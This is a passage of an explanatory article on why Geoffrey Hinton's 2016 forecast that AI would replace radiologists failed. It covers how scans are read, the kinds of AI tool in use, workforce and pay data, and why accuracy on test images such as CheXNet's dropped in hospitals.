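# Why AI did not replace radiologists as predicted, and what that teaches forecasters

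## How a scan is read and where AI enters

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body to diagnose and sometimes treat disease. The images come from X-rays, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and nuclear medicine, in which a camera detects a radioactive tracer inside the patient. Radiology has more AI software than any other specialty. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind much of that software, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, hospitals cannot find enough of them. Understanding why requires some knowledge of what happens to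 a scan between the doctor who orders it and the doctor who acts on it.

A radiologist is a medical doctor, while the person who runs the scanner is a technologist (in Britain, a radiographer). *What Is a Radiologist?*, from the American College of Radiology, puts the training at 13 years or more, the last four in a residency after medical school. Many radiologists then train for another year or two in a narrower field. Diagnostic radiologists interpret images and write reports for other doctors, and many of their patients never meet them. According to *What does a radiologist do?* (2026), a page that the American radiology societies keep for patients, a doctor who mentions having reviewed a patient's scan has usually read the radiologist's report or gone over the images with the radiologist.

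### One chest CT, from order to report

Suppose a 60-year-old has been coughing for two months and losing weight, and a hospital doctor wants a CT of the chest. The doctor fills in an electronic request, listing the symptoms and asking whether there is a tumour. *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025), published by the Royal College of Radiologists, the British professional body, sets out the steps that follow.

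Someone in the radiology department, often a radiologist, first checks that CT is the right test for the question. British law requires a human to make this check for any scan that uses radiation. The department then chooses the protocol, which specifies the part of the body to scan, how thin the slices should be, whether to inject contrast dye and how long to wait after the injection before scanning. A scan for a blood clot in the lungs only works if the dye is in the lung arteries during the scan. A follow-up of a known nodule (a small round spot in the lung) usually needs no dye. To choose the protocol, staff use the request, earlier scans, blood tests and the medical notes, and sometimes talk to the doctor who requested the scan.

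On the day of the scan, the technologist confirms the patient's identity and history, runs the scanner, and checks that the images are good enough to answer the clinical question before the patient gets off the table. As *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* describes, the scanner produces hundreds of slices in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, and a router sends them to the hospital's picture archive. The archive software then adds the scan to a worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their cases.

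The scan then waits for a radiologist to read it. Emergency scans are read as soon as possible, while routine ones can wait much longer. The Royal College wants hospitals to time the wait for the scan separately from the wait for the report, because people outside radiology often think the process ends with the scan. AI software that speeds up reading shortens only the wait for the report.

Eventually a radiologist opens the study alongside the patient's earlier images and scrolls through the slices several times, at different brightness settings for lung, soft tissue and bone. The request asked about a tumour, but the radiologist is responsible for checking everything in the images, including the heart, the spine and the top of the liver. The radiologist dictates the report into voice-recognition software and inserts stored text for the routine parts. The report describes the findings, gives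 the likely diagnoses and advises on what to do next. If a trainee dictated it, a senior colleague checks it. Once signed, the report is final and can go to the treating doctor.

If the scan shows something urgent that nobody expected, such as a clot in a lung artery, the radiologist also calls the treating doctor or sends a critical alert. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers automatic alerts that the recipient has to acknowledge, because manual methods are far more likely to fail.

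### Hospital, remote and interventional work

A hospital radiologist may take part in all of these steps except running the scanner, and also teaches trainees and discusses difficult cases with surgeons and cancer specialists. (How much of the day this leaves for reading images is a disputed figure.)

Remote radiologists' work consists only of going through the queue, reading the images and dictating reports. Remote reading began in the 1990s as overnight cover, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in *International Perspectives on Remote Radiology*, and many staff radiologists then began using workstations at home during the COVID pandemic. In a 2021 survey of American radiologists, nearly 40% said they worked remotely. In *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, Carey reports that among 4,333 American listings from the first quarter of 2026,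 49.3% of posts at radiology groups owned by private-equity firms required no physical presence, compared with 12.8% of those at hospital systems. Jean Seely, who runs breast imaging at The Ottawa Hospital, told the RSNA that the biggest difficulty with remote reading is not being able to examine the patient, and that some women have to come back on another day to see a radiologist in person.

At the other extreme, interventional radiologists thread instruments into the body while watching them on live images, to treat a tumour or a blocked artery with less injury than surgery would cause. They would still have to do most of that work even if software interpreted every image perfectly. So a forecast that AI will replace "radiologists" is about the diagnostic part of the profession, and it best fits those who read scans remotely.

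### Counting hits and misses

Claims about AI in radiology are usually stated as two numbers, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears.

In a hypothetical set of 100 chest X-rays, ten show disease. (Published rates of disease range from 1% to 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.) A reader who flags nine of the ten has a sensitivity of 90%, and the tenth patient is a false negative. If the same reader clears 81 of the 90 healthy patients, specificity is also 90%, and the other nine are false positives. Half of the 18 flagged patients are therefore healthy, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. At the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would be larger for a rarer disease.

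Most image-analysis software produces a score, and someone has to choose the score above which it raises a flag. Moving this cut-off can improve either sensitivity or specificity while worsening the other. A lower cut-off might catch the tenth patient but produce 27 false alarms instead of nine, which would raise sensitivity to 100% and cut specificity to 70%. A sensitivity figure is therefore of very little use without the matching specificity.

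Human readers have false negatives too, so European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Suppose ten women in a batch have cancer and each reader spots eight of them. Together the readers flag all ten if they miss different women, but the second reading finds no extra cancers if they miss the same two. Real pairs of readers fall somewhere between. A second reader also adds false alarms, so programmes need a way to settle disagreements, such as a discussion or a third reader. Double reading uses a lot of radiologists' time on healthy women. Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software, says around 97% of mammograms are normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026).

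### Where software enters

AI can in principle help at any step. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into nine stages, from ordering the test to following up the patient, and finds that research concentrates on analysing images and writing reports, with much less on scheduling or billing. Choosing the protocol may be a good target. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) cites work in which software could have set the protocol for 69% of imaging studies with 95% accuracy. But the steps that matter most for radiologists' jobs come after the images are archived and before the report is signed, and the tools for those steps differ in what they leave for a doctor to do.

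**Assistive AI** provides findings to a radiologist who still reads the whole scan. In the coughing patient's case, the archive would forward the CT to a server that runs a nodule detector. The server would send back marks on the images, which the radiologist would check, and measurements that go into the dictated report. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a working system of this kind. Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example of why using both the software and a radiologist might help. Out of 100 nodules, the software finds 95 and the radiologist 90, but the radiologist will see some of the five the software missed. Together they can therefore do better than either alone, as long as the radiologist keeps the correct marks and rejects the wrong ones.

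That checking takes time. In Imaging Technology News's *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz says that detection and triage tools can in some ways slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false. Software that drafts text looks more promising for saving time. It also counts as assistive, since a doctor edits and signs the result. One product writes the "impression", the short conclusion of a report, from the findings the radiologist dictated, and reportedly saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift.

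**Triage AI** changes the order of the queue. Software analyses each scan on arrival and moves up those that appear to show an urgent problem, typically bleeding in the brain or a clot in the lungs (*Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, 2026). If the coughing patient had a clot, the scan might move from fortieth place to first, and a radiologist would then read it as usual. In the United States, makers must present these tools as being for flagging and prioritising only, not for detecting or diagnosing disease, as the regulatory-affairs society RAPS explains in *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*.

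A hospital in Singapore tested AI triage and AI report drafting together (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*). Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays from an AI-ordered queue with AI-drafted findings. The median time to write a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and the average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

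The new order can explain little of that second drop. Moving one scan up a queue moves others down, yet the normal X-rays, which now came last, were also finished 89% sooner. Sridharan and colleagues credit the faster report writing. The effect of the reordering is visible within the AI-assisted session, where critical cases took 42 minutes on average and normal ones 88. The size of the gains calls for caution because everyone did the unaided session first and the study measured speed but not accuracy. The radiologists also edited the drafts, deleting at least one of the software's findings in 47% of cases and adding a missing one in 3%.

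**Autonomous AI** issues a result that no doctor checks. Little of it exists for CT, so the example here reads a simpler image, the plain chest X-ray. Oxipit's ChestLink received the CE mark, a European safety certificate, in March 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. If the software classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, it issues the final report. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist.

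Oxipit, in *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?*, gives two reasons for limiting autonomous reporting to normal X-rays: radiologists disagree about subtle disease, and they know the patient's history while the software has only the image. Even by the company's most favourable figures, radiologists would still read 70 of every 100 chest X-rays in primary care. Up to 80 of the 100 may be normal, and ChestLink could sign off up to 30 of those, so about 50 of the 70 left for radiologists would be normal. Vara's certificate, from September 2026, permits the same arrangement for screening mammograms.

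A hospital that "uses AI" may be using any of these, and they affect the demand for radiologists very differently. Langlotz notes that triage leaves the same number of scans to read, and he assumes in his five-year projection that it saves 1% of reading time. He also assumes that autonomous tools could take over 50% of mammograms and 40% of plain X-rays, but only 3% of everything else, a figure he calls speculative. Only some of these assumptions rest on published measurements. American regulators also set a much higher bar for approving autonomous tools.

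### Why radiology looked easy to automate

Remote reading is perhaps the best argument that radiologists were replaceable. To the hospital, a radiologist working at home is a service that receives image files and sends back text. Software could in principle do the same without a robot, a new building or any change to the scanner. Few other doctors work like this, since surgeons operate by hand and family doctors have to interview the patient first.

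The work is also repetitive, which suits software that learns from examples. The Singapore hospital alone reported 145,063 chest X-rays in 12 months. Archives hold years of such images along with doctors' reports on them, which gave developers plenty of examples to train on. CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from 2017, learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But a typical department carries out more than 50 types of imaging study on any given day, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, and a model trained on chest X-rays can't read a knee scan.

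Finally, it seemed possible to mark a reading right or wrong, because a nodule is either there or not, and a biopsy or a later scan can often confirm which. Researchers can therefore give a radiologist and a program the same images and compare their sensitivity and specificity, which would be much harder to do for a psychiatrist's advice. Mousa lists these clear benchmarks, along with digital inputs and pattern-recognition tasks, among the reasons radiology looked ready for AI to replace humans. In practice, though, the reference standard is often another doctor's opinion. Sridharan and colleagues used a single radiologist's unaided reading and did not seek confirmation from CT or tissue samples, because routine care would not have included it.

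## What was predicted and what happened to radiologists

### Hinton's forecast and his correction

On 27 October 2016, Geoffrey Hinton spoke at a machine learning conference held by the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto's business school. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do a lot better than radiologists, because it would get a lot more experience. (Deep learning means training a many-layered neural network on large numbers of examples, in this case scans.) DOTmed, a trade news site, took these words from the video. Many retellings leave out a sentence that a radiology resident quoted in The New Republic in October 2024: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

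Hinton also likened radiologists to the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. Gans, a Toronto economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling. In Mukherjee's New Yorker article *AI versus MD* (2017), Hinton mentions having also made the remark at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well". When interviewed for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he remembered only the hospital lecture and said he hadn't thought of it as a public statement.

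Hinton's remark combined three forecasts that can come true separately: what AI can do in a test (capability), how widely people use it in practice (deployment), and what happens to jobs and pay (employment). He stated only the capability forecast, but his advice depended on all three, since hospitals would have to adopt the software and then find that they needed fewer doctors. Gans similarly separates Hinton's prediction, which lay within his expertise, from his prescription, which depended on a lot outside it.

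Anyone who accepted the premises had good reason to follow the advice, though, because training takes so long. A student who entered an American medical school in autumn 2016 and later trained in a radiology subspecialty would have started work in 2026 or 2027, just as Hinton's longer deadline ran out.

In May 2025, Hinton told The New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly and hadn't made clear that he meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong on timing but not on direction. The blog post *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) reproduces much of the newspaper's article. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* quotes his new forecast that a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most medical images.

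This correction fits only part of what he said in 2016. "Do a lot better than radiologists" could mean better at reading images. But software that reads images well is not a reason to stop training radiologists if the rest of the job still needs people, and "plenty of radiologists already" was a remark about staffing.

Hinton's account in the Big Technology interview is franker. He gives two reasons why the forecast was bad. The demand for scans is elastic, meaning that people use more of them as they get cheaper and faster, so more efficient radiologists led to more scans. He also knew too little about the job. His picture of a radiologist came from one former student, a doctor who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a post in which he only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans in the end, with radiologists consulting on a few tricky ones. Asked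 whether there will be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know. So he has kept the forecast about capability, stretched its timetable and given up the one about employment. (In 2023, according to The New Republic, he put parity between deep learning and radiologists another 10 or 15 years away.)

### Other forecasts, 2016 to 2019

Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist who helped design the US Affordable Care Act, said something similar before Hinton did in 2016. In his keynote at the American College of Radiology's meeting that spring, he suggested that computers might replace radiologists within four to five years, according to the imaging company Carestream.

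Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) made a more careful version of the prediction in *Predicting the Future*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in September. They wrote that machine learning "will displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" (pathologists examine tissue samples), and that this would take "years, not decades". They argued that both specialties consist largely of interpreting digital images, which can be fed straight to an algorithm. They expected large archives of images and better computer vision to soon make algorithms more accurate than humans, and added that an algorithm works as well at 2 a.m. as at 9 a.m. Citing a 2008 trial, they argued that computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on an image for a human reader, could already replace the second reader of a mammogram.

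Obermeyer and Emanuel expected AI to improve diagnosis more slowly in medicine generally than in radiology. They wrote that the right answer is unclear for many conditions, medical records are messy, and developers have to build and validate a separate model for each diagnosis. They contrasted this with radiology's binary judgments, such as malignant or benign. But radiology turned out to need separate models too. Mousa, quoted by Gans, points out that most radiology software looks for a single finding in one type of image. The "right answer" for a chest X-ray may also be just another radiologist's opinion.

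Emanuel was blunter in an article for the Journal of the American College of Radiology later that year. He wrote that driverless cars had gone from scepticism to reality in ten years, and that reading a CT or MRI scan was "much easier than driving" because the image doesn't move and no deer jump out of it. Siegel and Schilling quote and attack the passage in *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* (2017).

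Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who founded Google's deep-learning project, told The Economist in June 2016 that machines might threaten a radiologist's job more than that of the radiologist's assistant, because the assistant "does so many different things". (The blogger JL reposted the article as *Could Automation Actually Create More Jobs Than It Destroys?* (2016).) Ng's critics soon used the same argument to defend radiologists, who also do many different things.

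The article also reports that Enlitic, a start-up, had tested its lung-cancer software against three radiologists working together. The software missed no cancers, while the radiologists missed 7%, but the article doesn't give the software's false-positive rate. The software was also "50% better" at classifying malignant tumours. Enlitic's chief executive, Igor Barani, thought it would make average practitioners into experts and add capacity where specialists were scarce, and he wasn't predicting unemployment.

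Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, made the most extreme predictions. In Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* (2017), he praised Zebra Medical Vision, an Israeli company that was offering to read any image in India for a dollar, and promised "better results than a radiologist". His firm had invested in Zebra. In a podcast the same year, he said AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. AuntMinnie's *Venture capitalist* reported that in April 2019 he told a Toronto audience that "radiologists are toast", and that anyone still practising in ten years would be "killing patients every day". DOTmed's report of the same speech puts the timeline at closer to 15 years. The deadline from that speech, 2029 or 2034 depending on the report, has not yet passed.

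President Barack Obama said in 2016 that radiologists were already losing their jobs to AI, according to an American College of Radiology contributor to HealthManagement's *Do AI and machine learning herald the end of radiology?* (2018). The contributor knew of no case in which that had happened.

### Those who disagreed

Most radiologists who worked on AI thought the forecasts were wrong, and some said so within weeks. At the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in November 2016, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told a plenary session that AI would augment the profession, not make it obsolete (reported in RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology*, 2016). Three days later, the meeting included a debate on whether machines would replace radiologists.

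In August 2016, one of the debaters, Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic, had already taken a position between the camps. He expected software to start writing reports on simple studies, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, in as little as five years, and computers to do most diagnostic imaging in 15 to 20. But according to Ridley, in *How soon will deep learning affect radiology?*, he didn't think this should scare radiologists. ChestLink, the software that signs off normal chest X-rays, got its European certificate in March 2022, five years and seven months after his forecast.

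Eliot Siegel, another of the debaters, was much more dismissive. In a 2017 editorial, he and Schilling called the predictions "absolute nonsense". To show how many obstacles remained besides accuracy, Siegel imagined a robot teleported from the distant future to 2017 that could interpret images as well as any radiologist. Collecting the data and doing the tests the US Food and Drug Administration required might still take as long as 20 years. He also asked who would insure the robot's maker and who would be liable for a missed cancer, and he added that radiologists do much besides interpret images, including teaching, counseling and checking quality. These objections have held up better than his views on the technology. He thought a machine would need general AI to replace a radiologist, and that this was at least 20 years away and perhaps more than 100. That estimate looks much less safe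 now than it did then.

Other dissenters accepted more of the AI researchers' claims about AI's capabilities. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, argued from 2016 onwards that radiologists should become managers of information, a change that would preserve the job. Ridley's *How can radiologists prepare for future of AI?* summarises a later article in which they argued that AI would combine scans with genetic, anatomical and other data, and that someone would have to explain what an image meant for a particular patient.

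The best-known line against the forecasts comes from Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*: "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." He pointed out that a catalogue of radiology diagnoses has nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and findings, while researchers were comparing AI with radiologists on one disease or a handful. He also cited two precedents, MRI and CAD. Some people had expected MRI to make radiologists unnecessary because its images showed abnormalities so clearly, but experts were still needed to set up the machines and to tell real findings from artefacts. Obermeyer and Emanuel had cited CAD as a sign of progress, but Langlotz wrote that by 2019 there was persuasive evidence that it had made no appreciable difference to radiologists' accuracy.

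Self-interest doesn't fully explain these disagreements. Khosla had money in radiology AI and radiologists had their jobs to defend, but Langlotz held stock options in companies developing imaging AI and still didn't think it would replace his colleagues.

Economists had no such stake, or less of one, and they looked at the job as a bundle of tasks. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), a book on the economics of AI, Gans and his co-authors Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb discussed Hinton's statement at length and named five roles that would remain for humans, at least in the short and medium term:

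- choosing which image to take
- using live images during procedures
- interpreting the machine's output
- training machines on new technologies
- overruling the machine, perhaps because of something it had no information about

They said these roles might go to other specialists instead of radiologists, or to a new profession, such as one combining radiology and pathology.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, then went through the US government's official description of the occupation, found 29 tasks in it, and judged that image-recognition AI directly affected only two. The share of the work that AI could take over may be more than two twenty-ninths, because one of the two is interpreting scans, which takes up far more of a radiologist's time than, say, advising on which equipment to buy, and many radiologists never do some of the other tasks. The economists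 did not conclude whether the number of radiologists would rise or fall. Faster reading would mean fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed fixed, but it could mean more if faster and cheaper reading led to enough extra scans. The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* was more definite in June 2018, telling trainee radiologists that it was "probably safe to carry on".

### Jobs and pay ten years later

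The United States now has more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Christoph Herpfer, a University of Virginia economist who studies the market for doctors, said in an interview for Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) that their number had grown by about 10% over ten years. "The exact opposite of this prediction has happened," he said, pointing to a huge shortage.

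Pay has risen too. Medscape, a news site for doctors, surveyed their incomes and found an average of $571,000 for radiologists in 2025, up 9% in a year. Gans repeats a lower 2025 figure from Mousa, $520,000, without naming a survey. This lower figure was the second-highest average of any specialty and more than 48% above 2015. The two figures probably don't conflict. A 9% rise to $571,000 implies about $524,000 the year before, so the lower figure may well describe 2024 incomes from a survey published in 2025. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation, and US prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the real increase was much smaller than 48%.

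Employers meanwhile struggle to fill posts. RadBoard.io, a radiology recruiting platform, counted 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470, or about one in five, had been open for more than 60 days. The total depends on the counting method (Carey's sample for the first quarter of 2026 had 4,333), and a recruiting platform has some incentive to report a large number. The share of posts that stay open is probably a better guide to how hard they are to fill.

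Hospitals have also expanded radiology training, the reverse of what Hinton advised. In 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 residency places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than in 2024. The main projections don't show a decline in jobs either. According to an American College of Radiology study cited by the New York Times, the workforce will grow steadily until 2055, though a projection that far ahead can't allow for much of what AI may do. Langlotz tries to account for AI in a task-based model that covers only five years, and finds job losses unlikely in that time. In his model AI slows the growth in the need for radiologists, but the rising number of scans adds more work than AI saves.

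Hospitals are also short of other imaging staff. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Patrick O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, about 600 fewer than normal for a labour market of its size. Over the past year, employers there made about one hire for every four postings. Software that interprets images does not relieve that shortage, and could make it worse if it leads doctors to order more scans.

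These figures are all American. Other countries pay radiologists and fund their training differently, so the pay rises in particular may not apply there.

### Why headcount is a weak test

The 10% growth is the least informative of these numbers for judging Hinton's forecast, because the number of radiologists responds slowly to demand. Next year's total equals this year's, plus those who finish training, minus those who leave. The number who finish depends on how many residency places programmes offered about five years earlier. If demand for radiologists doubled tomorrow, their number would hardly grow for years, however much hospitals were willing to pay.

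A shortage can also hide a fall in demand. Suppose a region needs 120 radiologists but has only 100, leaving 20 vacancies. If hospitals buy software that does the work of 15, the region needs 105 but still employs 100. Someone looking only at headcount would conclude that the software had no effect. The effect shows up in vacancies, which fall from 20 to five, and in pay, because hospitals compete less fiercely for staff. Headcount would fall only if the software did the work of more than 20 radiologists.

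If AI had successfully replaced radiologists, the effect would have shown up first in pay and vacancies, and the American figures show no sign of it. Demand has grown by more than whatever labour AI has saved, but the figures don't measure that saving. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez takes from the Journal of the American College of Radiology, and the shortage might have been worse without AI. High pay also doesn't show whether software reads scans well. A hospital may be desperate for radiologists because the software fails, or because the law requires a doctor to sign off on its readings even when they are correct.

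### Whether the forecasts put students off

Even a wrong forecast that a profession will disappear can shrink it by scaring away people who would have joined. There are many stories of this happening in radiology. The resident who wrote in The New Republic knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of the predictions. Siegel received dozens of worried letters, emails and questions from students, trainees and practising radiologists. A first-year resident in Portugal wrote that they were rethinking their choice of specialty and wondered whether the job would shrink to approving a machine's reports.

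Some of the discouragement came from senior doctors. Even before Hinton's panel, doctors writing in HealthManagement (2016) said they had warned residents off neuroradiology and, mainly at cancer hospitals, abdominal radiology, because they expected the prospects to shrink soon. The Association of American Medical Colleges recounts that Fishman, a radiologist who has been a professor at Johns Hopkins since 1980, told a young colleague about to start a first job to be glad not to be a pathologist. The colleague's wife was just graduating as one, and Fishman advised, "Put away as much money as you can really fast."

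In 2022 the European Society of Radiology, in *Attracting the next generation of radiologists*, was still urging radiologists to correct students' belief that AI would replace the profession. In 2026 Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the hype about AI might discourage students from entering the field and worsen the shortage of radiologists.

None of this measures how many people changed their minds. Langlotz wrote in 2019 that the predictions had "initially" given medical students pause, which suggests he thought the effect was already fading, and Reincke describes radiology as one of the most competitive programmes to get into. As long as applicants outnumber places, another student takes the place of anyone who is scared off and just as many radiologists qualify, which is also why headcount is a poor test. The forecasts could have reduced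 the supply of radiologists only if they had left places empty or led hospitals to offer fewer, and by 2025 hospitals were offering more than ever.

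## Why accuracy on test images did not carry over to hospitals

Hospitals may still need so many radiologists partly because AI reads scans less accurately in practice than in published tests. There is plenty of evidence of this loss of accuracy, though it is typically smaller than in the best-known examples. It has several causes, and collecting more images would fix only some of them.

### What CheXNet's test measured

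CheXNet, the pneumonia detector from 2017, is a standard example of software beating radiologists. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported in *CheXNet* that it performed "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The Stanford team included Andrew Ng and Langlotz.

The team used 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients, published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software labeled each X-ray by searching the radiologist's original report for 14 findings. An X-ray counted as showing pneumonia if the software found pneumonia in that report.

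Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years' experience labelled 420 X-rays from the same collection. The team scored each of the five readers (the four radiologists and CheXNet) against the other four, treating each of their answers in turn as the truth. It did not use laboratory results or later scans to establish who had pneumonia. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the disease). CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best of them scored 0.442.

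These are low scores for everyone. If two readers flag the same number of X-rays for pneumonia, an F1 of 0.4 means that each flagged only four in ten of the X-rays the other did. The test showed that CheXNet agreed with the other readers slightly more often than a typical radiologist did. A hospital could not work out from this how many cases of pneumonia the software would find. The readers also had no patient history or side view, limitations that Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge.

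The training labels have problems too. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out that an X-ray alone can't establish pneumonia, because the diagnosis also depends on the patient's symptoms. Radiologists also differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis, so a label taken from a report partly reflects the writer's habits. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, had noted in 2017 that many of the NIH patients labelled as having a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that treats it. A network could learn to spot the drain, which is easy to see, and then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

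### Distribution shift and shortcuts

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested CheXNet only on X-rays from the same collection as its training images. Other hospitals have different scanners, patients and routines. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

Zech and colleagues measured its effect on pneumonia detectors that used the same network design as CheXNet. They trained one model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, one on the NIH's and one on both, then tested them on new X-rays from those two sources and from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

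| Trained on | New X-rays from the same source | The other large source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops on outside X-rays were statistically significant. The other two occurred when models trained on a single source were tested on X-rays from Indiana. Only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to rule out a real loss.

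The combined model scored 0.931 on the mixture of X-rays from both sources, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as the model trained on each source. It did well on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Zech and colleagues calculated that a model could earn an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture just by identifying where each X-ray came from and giving all of Mount Sinai's a higher score, without assessing the lungs at all.

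A network trained to recognise where an X-ray was taken correctly identified 99.95% of those from the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technologists place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. The network could also identify the source from most other parts of the image, perhaps because of differences in processing or file compression.

Relying on such clues instead of signs of the disease is called shortcut learning. To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was encouraging it, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources. When 5% of patients from each source had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641, so anyone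 choosing by the first score alone would have picked the model that did worse in Indiana.

The problem also arises within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of the machine was a clue to the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference in machines only afterwards, by looking through the images.

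Researchers repeated the mistake during the COVID pandemic, when many trained detectors on whatever scans they could find. If the infected patients' scans come from one place and the healthy patients' from another, a model can score well without learning anything about the disease. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when it was tested on a different dataset.

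### Difficult cases left out of the test

A test can also overstate a model's accuracy by leaving out the scans that are hardest to read. According to Mousa, image collections often include only unambiguous diagnoses, typically ones that two or three experts agree on or that a tissue sample confirms. They also leave out images that are blurry, too dark or taken from an odd angle. Most of the remaining cases are ones doctors already get right. Mousa describes a 2022 study in which a pneumonia detector performed worse when the disease was mild or when the patient had another condition that looks similar, such as fluid around the lungs. A radiologist also told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding, because metal causes bright streaks on the image.

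Researchers still select cases this way, and usually say so. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* (January 2026) tested a general-purpose model on collapsed lungs, but left out children with other lung diseases, chest tubes or imaging artefacts. The paper warns that the resulting set is "clean" and unlike the cases doctors see in an emergency department.

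Aidoc's triage tool, which American hospitals use to find clots in the lung arteries, misses more of the difficult cases. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, tested it on 30,678 CT scans from an academic health system with 17 facilities. The tool flagged 99.3% of patients with the largest clots, which straddle the fork of the main artery, but only 72.9% of those whose clots were confined to the smallest branches. It caught 89.7% of fresh clots and 65.3% of older ones.

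Overall sensitivity was 86.8%, but this figure depends on the mix of patients. If the test had included only large clots, the same software would have scored above 91%. Radiologists also miss small clots more often than large ones, so the pattern doesn't show that the software is worse than they are. The study couldn't have shown that the software is better either, because its right answers came from the radiologists' reports, as extracted by a language model. A clot that the software found and the radiologist missed would count as a false alarm.

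Even this test was easier than work in a hospital, which can't leave out patients whose scans are hard to read. The main analysis left out about a quarter of the original 40,490 scans because the radiologist had reported being unsure about a clot or had described the scan as too poor to judge.

### Why most alarms are false when disease is rare

A model can be much less useful in a clinic than in testing, even with the same sensitivity and specificity, because test sets usually contain a far larger share of diseased patients than clinics do.

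If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is tested on 1,000 people, 500 of whom have the disease, it correctly flags 450 people and wrongly flags 50. Its positive predictive value is 90%, because 450 of the 500 people it flags have the disease.

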